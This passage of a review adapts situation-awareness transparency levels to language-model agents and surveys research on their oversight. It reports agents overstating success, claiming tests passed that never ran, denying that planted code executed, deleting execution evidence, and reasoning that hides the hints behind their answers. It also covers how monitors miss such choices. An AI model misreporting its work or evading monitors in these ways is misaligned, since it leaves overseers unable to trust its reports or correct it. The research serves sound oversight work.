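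Side effects belong at Level 3 because they are consequences of the action, even though they are not part of the goal. The owner might be happy with every file on the list and still refuse the move because her accounting software links to those files. A dry run lists the moves without making them, so she can inspect part of the forecast in advance.

Reversibility fits at Level 3. The 2014 model does not mention it, but it is probably the most important addition for an agent that acts by itself. If the owner can restore the files with one click, letting the agent try carries less risk. Syed and colleagues divide uses of agents into risk tiers largely by reversibility. Their "critical" tier covers irreversible harm, in areas such as healthcare and infrastructure, and their "high" tier covers significant but recoverable damage, such as a faulty release of code. The archive job could change tiers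 if the 30 days expire before anyone notices a mistake.

### How the laboratory agents differed

Each agent in the SAT experiments had one job. The IMPACT planner's designers knew which factors would matter, such as speed and fuel, and could give each a fixed place on the screen.

A general-purpose agent doesn't allow this. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, point out that earlier agents mostly had well-structured inputs and outputs, while modern ones generate new text and can use a wide range of tools. They describe an agent fixing a bug in a shared code repository. It might overlook the requirement that the fix work with older versions, change the program but not its tests, introduce a security weakness, or remove an unrelated feature. No single gauge would reveal all these problems, and a display designed around them would be of little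 use when the agent's task is archiving files.

Language-model agents therefore mostly describe their work in free text. Text can cover any subject, but readers struggle to see what it leaves out. When the Recommender in the Western Australian experiments missed a hazard, students could at least notice a gap on the graph, whereas a paragraph about the archive that never mentions automatic renewals has no visible gap. Fixed fields can make some omissions visible. If every request for approval has a line headed "Can this be undone?", the owner can see when the agent has left it blank.

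Plans also change while the agent works. Suppose the archive runs out of space after 700 files, and the agent decides to compress the remaining 440 and delete the originals. The owner approved a move that she could undo, but deletion may be permanent. This changes the Level 3 forecast, so a trace that still showed the approved plan and the 30-day promise would be wrong about both. The vehicle in the dynamic SAT model could also replan, but only by choosing another way to drive, whereas an agent with a terminal may switch to a kind of action that nobody had considered when the user gave permission.

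The same request can also produce different behaviour on different days. According to Bansal and colleagues, this can happen even when the underlying model is set to give the same output for the same input, because the agent's surroundings change as it acts. The owner who watched the agent archive one set of files can't assume it will take the same steps with the next. This weakens Lyons's case for leaving an agent's general way of reasoning to training.

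### When the user is not watching

Participants in the laboratory sat in front of the display, but Syed and colleagues define a language-model agent partly as a system that acts far more often than a person checks on it. The owner in the example might give the instruction, go to a meeting and come back two hours later.

Situation awareness concerns what is happening now and what will happen soon, but someone who has been away also needs to know what she missed, including any departures from the plan, decisions made on her behalf and actions she can still undo. The SAT model includes progress and past performance, but it doesn't cover how someone should catch up on hundreds of actions. A complete log contains this information, but reading it may take longer than doing the archive job by hand.

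Users who stay at their desks have a related problem. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that an agent's user has to pursue her own goal while also overseeing the system, which means approving its actions, checking its choices and anticipating consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can review them. The Army pilots' trouble with a transparent display is a warning here, although the pilots had to keep all their tasks going, whereas a user can often let the agent wait.

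When the user is away, the agent may also need a decision that nobody is there to make. Mirsky and colleagues say that an agent has to decide when to act, ask, wait or hand back control, and that it must allow for slow replies and for actions already under way. Passing a decision to a person helps little if she lacks the time, context or expertise to make it. The message "Proceed with step 14?" would not help the owner when she returns from her meeting, because she would need to know that the archive is full and that the next step would delete files.

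### When the user's meaning is uncertain

Students in the IMPACT experiments had the commander's intent in writing. The owner has given the agent only the phrase "old customer files", and she may not have decided exactly what it means. She might want to hide former customers from the sales staff, free up disk space or comply with a rule on keeping personal data. Each purpose would require a different list of files.

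The dynamic SAT model handles this better than the original because it includes information that the person gives the agent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* proposed in 2018 adding a chat box through which operators could correct the IMPACT planner at any of the three levels. It noted that this would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could reliably read natural language. Language models can do this, so correcting an agent by chat is now a standard feature.

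The owner can therefore correct the agent at Level 1 ("only the files from the Leeds office"), Level 2 ("an unedited file doesn't mean they've left") or Level 3 ("nobody will need those links"). But she also needs evidence that the agent has understood the correction as she intended. Bansal and colleagues borrow the idea of common ground from research on conversation, where two people establish mutual understanding by presenting something and then confirming it. They list twelve challenges in communication between people and agents, of which five concern what the agent must convey to the user, three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and four, including verification and consistency, apply to both. A reply of "Understood" gives the owner little evidence, but if the agent shows the new rule, the new number of files and a few files that the rule only just includes or excludes, she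 can check its interpretation in a few seconds.

Corrections can be ambiguous. If the owner says to leave the Hendry file alone, she may mean during this job or permanently. Mirsky and colleagues illustrate this problem with a personal assistant that organises someone's week. The assistant has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints and recognise when priorities change. It may reschedule a routine appointment by itself but should not cancel an important meeting. They suggest that an agent's record of a person should show what supports each inference and whether that inference is still current. The owner could then see that the agent is leaving the Hendry file alone because of something she typed in March, and tell it that the reason no longer applies.

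An agent that asked about everything would avoid most misunderstandings but would hardly be worth using. If p is the chance that the agent has misread the request, L is the loss from acting on the misreading and c is the loss from asking, then the agent should ask when p × L is greater than c. Suppose a question takes two minutes of the owner's time and a wrongly archived batch takes five hours to sort out. The agent should ask if there is more than about a 0.7% chance that it has misunderstood (2 ÷ 300 minutes). If she can restore everything in four minutes, it should ask only when the chance is above 50%. This assumes that she answers promptly, that her answer settles the matter and that she would notice the mistake. It also requires a reasonable estimate of p, and an agent that has confidently misread her will estimate p far too low.

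The wording of the question also matters. The same paper on the dynamic SAT model cites a 1997 experiment on flight planning, in which 36% of the people who saw a system's poor recommendation before exploring the problem themselves chose it. The question "Archive everything not edited for two years?" is easy to answer, but the owner may accept the two-year cutoff merely because the agent suggested it. If the agent asks what she wants the archive for, she has to do more work, but her answer may show that editing dates are irrelevant.

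### Published adaptations

Researchers have begun to revise these ideas for newer agents. The three works below are proposals, and none reports an experiment testing whether its recommended scheme helps people oversee an agent.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) combines three transparency levels with the scale of the task and the sense through which the agent communicates. The task may be operational (an immediate action), tactical (a short sequence) or strategic (the overall aim), and the agent may communicate through sight, sound or touch. The examples are a delivery drone that beeps as it descends, a factory robot that makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when the robot is ready to drill, and a car that projects alternative routes onto the road. The paper mentions pilot deployments but gives no results from them.

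The task scale is useful for language-model agents because it separates kinds of information that the SAT model groups together. "Move former customers to the archive" and "call the move tool with these 1,140 file names" are both Level 1 information, but the owner can judge the first from her knowledge of the business and would look at the second only if something seemed wrong. The choice between sight, sound and touch matters less for an agent that works on files, and all three illustrations involve physical machines.

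Their levels also differ in content from the SAT model's, although both draw on Endsley. Level 1 covers only the system's current state, while goals move to Level 2 and planned actions to Level 3. "Level 1 transparency" for the archive agent could then mean a message that it is running normally, without stating its goal.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the Vector Institute in Toronto, lists seven "cognitive objects" that someone should be able to inspect: intent, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies, and outcomes. It does not use levels. The table shows roughly where the same information falls in each scheme.

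| Information | SAT model | Li and colleagues | Raza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Level 1 | Level 2 | Intent |
| Current state | Level 1 | Level 1 | Memory and state |
| Planned actions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Plans |
| Constraints | Level 2 | Level 2 | Policies, in part |
| Rejected options | Level 2 | Not listed separately | Plans |
| Predicted outcome | Level 3 | Level 3 | No separate object |

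In some respects, the survey's list suits software agents better than the SAT model does. It includes memory and tool use as separate items, and many of an agent's mistakes begin there. But "outcomes" in the list means actions taken and their effects, so predictions don't clearly fit anywhere. The owner could inspect all seven objects and still not know that the links will break, unless the agent had recorded that prediction as part of its plan.

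The survey emphasizes what has already happened because its purpose is largely to support audits. It proposes a "Minimal Explanation Packet", a standard record that the system assembles for each decision. The packet contains a summary of the plan with rejected alternatives, references to the evidence used, the tool inputs, outputs and errors, any safety rules that were triggered, measures of fairness, an estimate of energy use, and digital signatures with timestamps. Before releasing a result, the system checks that the record is intact and that the plan agrees closely enough with the logged actions. If a check fails, the system notifies a person and reverses what it can.

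For the archive job, this check would detect the switch from moving files to deleting them, but possibly only after the deletion. It would not detect a bad rule that the agent planned and followed consistently. The survey's example of a packet also records that the agent rejected a web search tool without giving a reason, which would help an investigator more than a user who has to decide whether the choice was sensible. Raza and colleagues do, however, want one underlying record to produce plain summaries for users, detailed traces for developers and signed evidence for auditors. They state that they offer no new empirical validation and leave user studies to future work.

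*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the theory behind these levels still holds. It starts from team situation awareness, which extends Endsley's three levels to people who depend on one another. Teammates coordinate well when they notice compatible things, interpret them in compatible ways and expect similar futures. The theory assumes that teammates who keep communicating will find and correct their misunderstandings.

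Open-ended agents weaken this assumption in three ways, according to the paper. The user can't know the agent's full course of action in advance, because the agent works it out as it goes. It is hard to establish how well grounded the agent's fluent explanations and results are. A new model, different instructions, extra tools or accumulated memories may also change what governs the agent's behaviour between sessions, so an owner who understands the agent well may be wrong about it a month later.

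Lou and colleagues argue that further interaction can make a misunderstanding worse under these conditions. Suppose the owner approves the first hundred files after a quick look. The agent may treat her approval as evidence that its rule is right and apply the rule more widely, and she may accept the next batch because it resembles the first. Each step seems reasonable, but neither the owner nor the agent has checked the original assumption.

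They introduce two useful terms for describing such failures. "Projection congruence" is the extent to which the person and the agent expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. The owner and the agent might both predict that a few current customers will end up in the archive, but the agent might consider this acceptable for the sake of a tidy drive. "Oversight decoupling" occurs when a person knows the state of the task but has lost track of how the agent is making decisions. The owner may know that the agent has moved exactly 600 files without knowing that it stopped using editing dates after the first 300.

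The argument is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual commentary and has no new data on how often any of this happens. Lou and colleagues still consider the three levels of perception, comprehension and projection useful for working out what a person needs to know. They criticise the belief that shared understanding, once achieved, will last without further effort. They suggest making the agent obtain fresh authorisation at certain points, such as before it extends the task beyond its original scope, commits resources irreversibly or passes work to outside tools. In the archive example, this would stop the agent before it deleted anything, whether or not the owner had been following the trace.

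### Several agents working together

Developers often divide a task among several language-model agents. One might find the old customer files, another might check them against company policy, and a third might move them, while a coordinating agent, often called an orchestrator, assigns the work. The laboratory systems are only a limited precedent. RoboLeader was an intermediary between the operator and a team of robots, and several programs contributed to an IMPACT plan, but in both systems the operator saw a single recommendation.

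The three levels apply to each agent separately, but a failure may occur in the communication between agents. Suppose the checking agent finds that 40 customers have open disputes and tells the orchestrator to exclude them. The orchestrator then leaves this out of its instruction to the agent that moves the files. The checking agent and the moving agent can each give a correct account of their own work, so the error is visible only in the messages. Mitchell and colleagues cite failures of this kind, in which one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or doesn't ask for it.

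If every agent can write to every other, three agents have three pairs to watch and ten agents have 45. An orchestrator that handles all the messages reduces this to one connection per agent, but the system then depends on how well the orchestrator passes them on.

Raza and colleagues propose four additions for such systems. The record should identify which agent made each decision, preserve the messages between agents, capture group patterns such as how the agents reached agreement, and link actions, tools, documents and agents in a provenance graph, which shows what came from what. In the archive example, an investigator could trace a wrongly moved file back to the instruction with the missing exception.

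*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what the builders of these systems want. It reports interviews with 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had other roles, such as design or product management.

Several participants wanted transparency mainly for debugging. One wanted to know at every moment what each agent knew, because that was where errors could enter. Another wanted a log showing what information the agents had fetched, which tools they had chosen and why, and how they had interacted. Most of this is Level 1 and Level 2 information. The nearest equivalents to Level 3 were confidence scores and clear statements of what a system can't do. Several participants thought users needed such statements,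 and one had considered letting users hide any answer below a confidence level they chose.

They disagreed about who should see the details. One thought it was too early to design transparency for ordinary users and that developers should come first. Another said that developers need detail to isolate a bug, while users need a clear summary of how the system works and what its strengths and weaknesses are. Naik and colleagues conclude that transparency has to serve developers, users and the people responsible for compliance, and that information that helps one group may overwhelm another or leave out what the other group needs.

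One participant suggested a scrollable group chat for agents that converse and a flow diagram for agents that follow a business process. Another objected that an interface need not be a chat just because agents exchange messages. For the archive job, a diagram would show the owner that the checking agent's results go through the orchestrator, while a chat would let her read the instruction that left out the exception. She would have to know roughly where to look in either case.

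The "catch-22" of the title came from a participant who said that businesses need transparency before they can rely on these systems, but that potential adopters first want proof that the systems work. Developers may then postpone transparency until something goes wrong. Another participant observed that people usually don't care about transparency until it becomes relevant to them. But developers can't use a log to explain a past failure unless somebody was already recording the messages.

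These interviews are useful evidence of what early builders find difficult, but they don't show which displays help. Naik and colleagues asked participants what transparency meant and how they approached it, but did not test whether a group chat, a diagram or a log helped anyone find a mistake. The participants also all worked for the same company and understood their systems far better than the owner of a small firm would.

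## Do an agent's plans, reasons and forecasts match what it does?

In the laboratory experiments, such as those with the Western Australian Recommender, the experimenters built both the agent and its display, so the display showed the agent's actual calculation, including its mistakes. Nothing guarantees that a language-model agent's account matches its work. The model can describe a check it never ran or give a sensible reason for a choice that had a different cause.

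An account is faithful if it matches what the agent did and what caused the agent to do it. Software can record what the agent did, so anyone with access to the record can check the account against it. Logs don't record causes, so researchers have to infer them from experiments. A faithful account can still describe an error, as the Recommender's graph did when it accurately showed a faulty calculation.

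### Level 1: the plan, the log and the report

The model behind a coding agent writes a plan and a final report, and the surrounding software logs its tool calls. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares all three in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of them come from one product, Claude Code. A language model extracted the planned steps and the reports' claims, and the researchers sorted these and the tool calls into six types of action, such as reading files, editing them and running commands.

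In the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Changing the plan is sometimes right, such as when an agent opens a file and finds that the bug is somewhere else. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan. But a user who approved the plan needs to know that the agent did not follow it.

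An agent's final report reveals little of what the agent did. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions. A language model's reconstruction of the mix of actions from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this brevity is welcome, because a list of every file the agent opened would be tedious to read. A sparse report also gives little warning of problems with the code, since reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

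Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift back towards the original plan. They measured how far the log (L) departs from the plan (P), and whether the report (R) resembles the plan more than the log:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

repair = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] ÷ |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, and vertical bars show the number of steps in a record. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test, but reads, edits and looks something up online. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. If the agent then reports that it edited and tested, both steps match the plan but only one matches the log, so repair is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

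The median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. Repair did rise with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55), and the researchers conclude that an agent's report leans towards the plan when its actions have departed from it. But some correlation would probably appear even if the plan had no influence on the report, because the highest possible score rises as the log departs further from the plan. If every planned step appears in the log in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the score can't be above zero.

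The individual cases are more persuasive. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and had not run them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give a better estimate of how common such claims are. They checked 435 reports against the preceding conversations and logs, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%) and three or more in 57. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported, so some of these claims may be true. Both studies use data from SWE-chat, so they do not confirm each other independently.

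Yang and colleagues examined 339 other claims to find out what goes wrong. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then conceded. Some claims fit more than one category in the table.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13% | It reported 14 pending tasks when the folder contained ten |
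| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | It blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating that component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | It called a new release "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old one |

These are mistakes that users noticed, so subtler ones are probably under-represented. In most of the examples the agent had done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch, but the pull request it was supposed to update belonged to a contributor's separate copy of the project. A log would show that the push succeeded, but the user would still have to notice where it went. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although the median time was under six minutes.

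An agent can also leave misleading evidence. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders containing a planted file that a program could load in place of the genuine module. In most trials where the planted code ran, the agent's final report didn't mention the problem. Thirteen reports did mention it, but in three of them the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. Some agents deleted or overwrote the file that marked an execution, so anyone who inspected only the finished folder would have missed it. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent can't edit it.

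### Choices the user never hears about

An agent's report can leave out the decision that matters most even if every sentence in it is true. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether a second language model, acting as a monitor, can find such decisions and point to the evidence. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples.

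SpecGAP deleted 484 requirements from the documents that describe software projects but left the code unchanged. The code therefore reflects choices that no remaining document mentions, such as how to score unanswered questions, a choice that could reverse a ranking. The monitor has to identify the missing requirements.

SilentSwap keeps the documents and adds five planted changes to each project's code. One change, for example, replaces exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, so a score no longer measures what its label implies. The project's existing tests still pass after every change. A separate test, hidden from the monitor, passes on the original code and fails on the altered code, which shows that the change is real.

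FeedbackTrace uses SWE-chat sessions in which the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor receives only the part of the session before the objection and has to identify the decision the agent should have asked the user about.

Eight models served as monitors. Each worked from the original material and also from a version that Sun and colleagues had reorganised to group and link related evidence. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 1.

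| Part | What the score measures | Original material | Reorganised material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing rules | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining what changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision the user disputed | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

Three of the monitors did worse on longer histories. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the FeedbackTrace examples in the shortest third, and in 42% of those in the longest third.

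False alarms are also a problem. In a separate test, half of the examples contained a decision worth raising. On real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the examples with such a decision and 88% of those without one, a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.1. GLM-5.3 did better with the reorganised material, flagging 54% of the examples with such a decision and 16% of those without (d′ of about 1.1), but it still missed nearly half of the decisions.

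The benchmark shows that giving the whole record to another model is not yet a dependable way to find out what the first one decided, at least when the monitor's reasoning is switched off or set to low, as it was here. The same models might do better with more reasoning. The scores do not measure how often agents keep consequential choices from their users, because every example in the main test contains one by design. In two of the three parts, the researchers created the gap themselves.

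### Level 2: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

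*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds of written hint led models to switch their answers 10,276 times, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, and bigger models were not consistently more faithful.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79% of cases, the professor's opinion in 54%, and a statement that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 36%. This is a problem for anyone supervising an agent, because earlier decisions and other people's suggestions routinely influence its work. If the owner of the customer files mentions a two-year cut-off, the agent may adopt it and then justify it on different grounds.

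The percentages depend heavily on the method. Young reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues (not the Chen of the SAT model) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in an earlier version of the test in 2025, whereas Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 75%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement account for the difference. Even on identical transcripts, the rate for the professor hint was 54% under one grading method and 97% under another. The lower figure comes from a grader that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The higher one comes from a method that first searched for key phrases, so a passing mention of the professor could count as acknowledgement.

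Users may not see the reasoning at all. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the programming interfaces for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models replace the full reasoning with a short summary, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model.

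Asking for a fuller explanation doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on the individual steps of its reasoning. On 100 questions about whether a text was positive or negative, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 14.1% for the necessity of its steps. When the prompt also asked it to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but the necessity score rose only to 15.4%. This task is easy for a modern model, so it may not have needed the steps. In a long repair job, an agent has to write down and reuse intermediate results, so its text is likely to matter more to what it does next.

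The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and the reasoning of later models is not necessarily easier to read. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for, a less demanding standard than faithfulness. OpenAI adds that its evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it instructed them to try.

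### Level 3: whether an agent can predict its own success

A forecaster is calibrated if events it rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If an agent reports 80% confidence that it will succeed at each of ten jobs but succeeds at only four, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points on those jobs.

Researchers often score forecasts made at several levels of confidence by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of forecasts at each level. For example, an agent might give 60 jobs a 90% chance of success, of which 45 succeed (75%), and another 40 jobs a 50% chance, of which 16 succeed (40%). The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points.

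An agent's forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which jobs to check. This happens when an agent succeeds on 35% of its jobs and predicts 35% for every one. To help with that decision, the agent must give higher estimates to the jobs that succeed than to those that fail, which is called discrimination. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

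Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied forecasts of success on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, a separate copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. The copies could read files but not run tests.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
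|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and seeing the finished code did not help them distinguish good work from bad. They did slightly better before seeing it, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code raises the models' confidence. On one task, a model put the chance of success at 45% before the work began, commenting that the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

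Falling confidence during a task was not a useful warning either. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks the agent went on to solve.

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. In one case, a standard reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix 25%, and it did fail. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, and a simple statistical correction produced better-calibrated estimates. The other two models may have become better at picking out failures, but the evidence is weak.

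Newer studies also found overconfidence. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) examined eight models controlling embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The models generally predicted near-complete success before starting, then lowered their forecasts towards the true result as the task went on. After finishing, they judged their success more accurately but also became more confident, which left calibration errors of 9% to 35%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence exceeded actual success under all three methods it tested. The scores were still useful for ranking, a better result than the near-chance ones Kaddour and colleagues reported. Whether an agent's confidence can help users identify riskier tasks probably depends on the kind of work.

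*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target of the forecast as the probability that the entire task eventually succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. It rejects rating each step, because a long task may have many acceptable next steps and only the outcome can be clearly judged right or wrong.

A user also faces uncertainty about facts and consequences. In the archive job, whether a firm is still a customer is a fact that can be checked in the billing records. Whether moving its folder will break a link in the accounting software is a question about consequences, and whether the agent can find and move the right files at all is a question about the plan. Earlier research, cited by both Young and Kaddour and colleagues, found that language models could predict fairly well which factual questions they would answer correctly. That ability evidently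 doesn't carry over to predicting the result of a long series of edits and commands. Kaddour and colleagues scored only whether the code solved the problem, so their results are weak evidence about whether an agent would foresee the broken link.

### What a record can confirm

A trace can be useful even if it isn't faithful. If the agent writes that it treated unedited files as belonging to former customers, the owner can reject that rule, whether or not it drove the agent's choice. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it describes the computation behind it imperfectly. A visible mistake in a trace is good evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of visible mistakes is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

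Software can check an agent's claims about completed work by comparing them with the log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and look for supporting evidence in the records. They tested it on 2,356 claims that people had been able to classify as faithful or unfaithful. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

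Those rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful and that the detector caught roughly 420, missed 60 and raised 40 false alarms. In one report, it flagged an agent's promise of "infinite scroll" on a page that had a "Load more" button. The test excluded claims that the records could not settle, so the results do not apply to them.

The table sorts the contents of each level by what can support them.

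| Level | What records can establish | What rests on the model's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool calls, their arguments and results, files changed, permissions | How the agent understood the goal, what it intends to do next |
| 2 | Which sources it opened, which requests the system refused | Which of them influenced the choice, why it rejected the alternatives |
| 3 | The result of a dry run, whether a backup exists, how past forecasts turned out | The chance that this job will succeed, side effects that nobody has tested |

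Level 1 therefore has the strongest support, although a log showing that a test passed doesn't establish that it was the right test. At Level 2, a log can rule out some explanations, since an agent can't have relied on billing records it never opened. But if the agent did open a file, the log can't show that the file determined the agent's decision.

Someone other than the agent also has to compare its report with the log of what it did, because an unchecked log gives the user little protection. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify its action. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37, but clear evidence of an independent validator in only four. The sample was not meant to be representative,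 and developers may have safeguards that they don't publish.

The most useful record for judging an agent's forecasts is a history of its earlier ones. If jobs that the agent gave an 80% chance of success have succeeded 40% of the time, the interface can display 40%, or at least show the history beside the agent's own figure. This requires a reasonable number of similar jobs and a reliable way to tell which succeeded. The history also has to restart when the developer replaces the model, because the old results may not describe the new model.

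## What have experiments with language-model agents found?

People who review a language-model agent's work miss many of its errors, even when they can see the full trace. Better displays have sped up reviews and, in some experiments, helped reviewers understand what happened, but there is little evidence so far that they help reviewers catch more wrong answers.

Only a handful of these experiments exist, and most did not use the SAT model, so assigning SAT levels to their displays takes some interpretation. Some used a live agent, which chose its actions while participants worked with it. Others used recordings of finished runs, or explanations prepared by the researchers. A recording lets every participant judge the same mistakes, but participants can't interrupt the agent or ask it questions.

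### A browser agent and its existing trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

In the first study, participants used the live agent with its existing trace, which showed the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The trace contained mostly Level 1 information, with some Level 2 information in the reasons for actions. Everyone had the same display, so the study could reveal problems with the trace but not measure its effect.

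Participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and to work out how much a family of four would save over four aquarium visits by buying annual passes. Among the attempts that finished, the person and the agent together gave a wrong result for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

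Most of these errors were small and easy to overlook. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the browser cart contained only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

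Some participants had doubts but did not act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Several found the trace long, repetitive, and hard to resume reading after working on something else.

Participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. This problem didn't arise in the IMPACT experiments, because the commander's messages determined which plan was right.

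### Three ways to summarise a finished run

In the second study, the researchers recorded the agent's runs and made three kinds of summary by hand. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, decided whether each answer was correct, with the original trace available beside the summary.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The cited summary briefly justified the answer and linked to screenshots. The third design listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. If a user asked for the price of a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains. In a task about a museum membership, one assumption was that the buyer did not want to bring guests.

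| Summary | SAT content | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Level 1 | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Cited summary | Level 1 and some Level 2 | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | The goal from Level 1, and Level 2 | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

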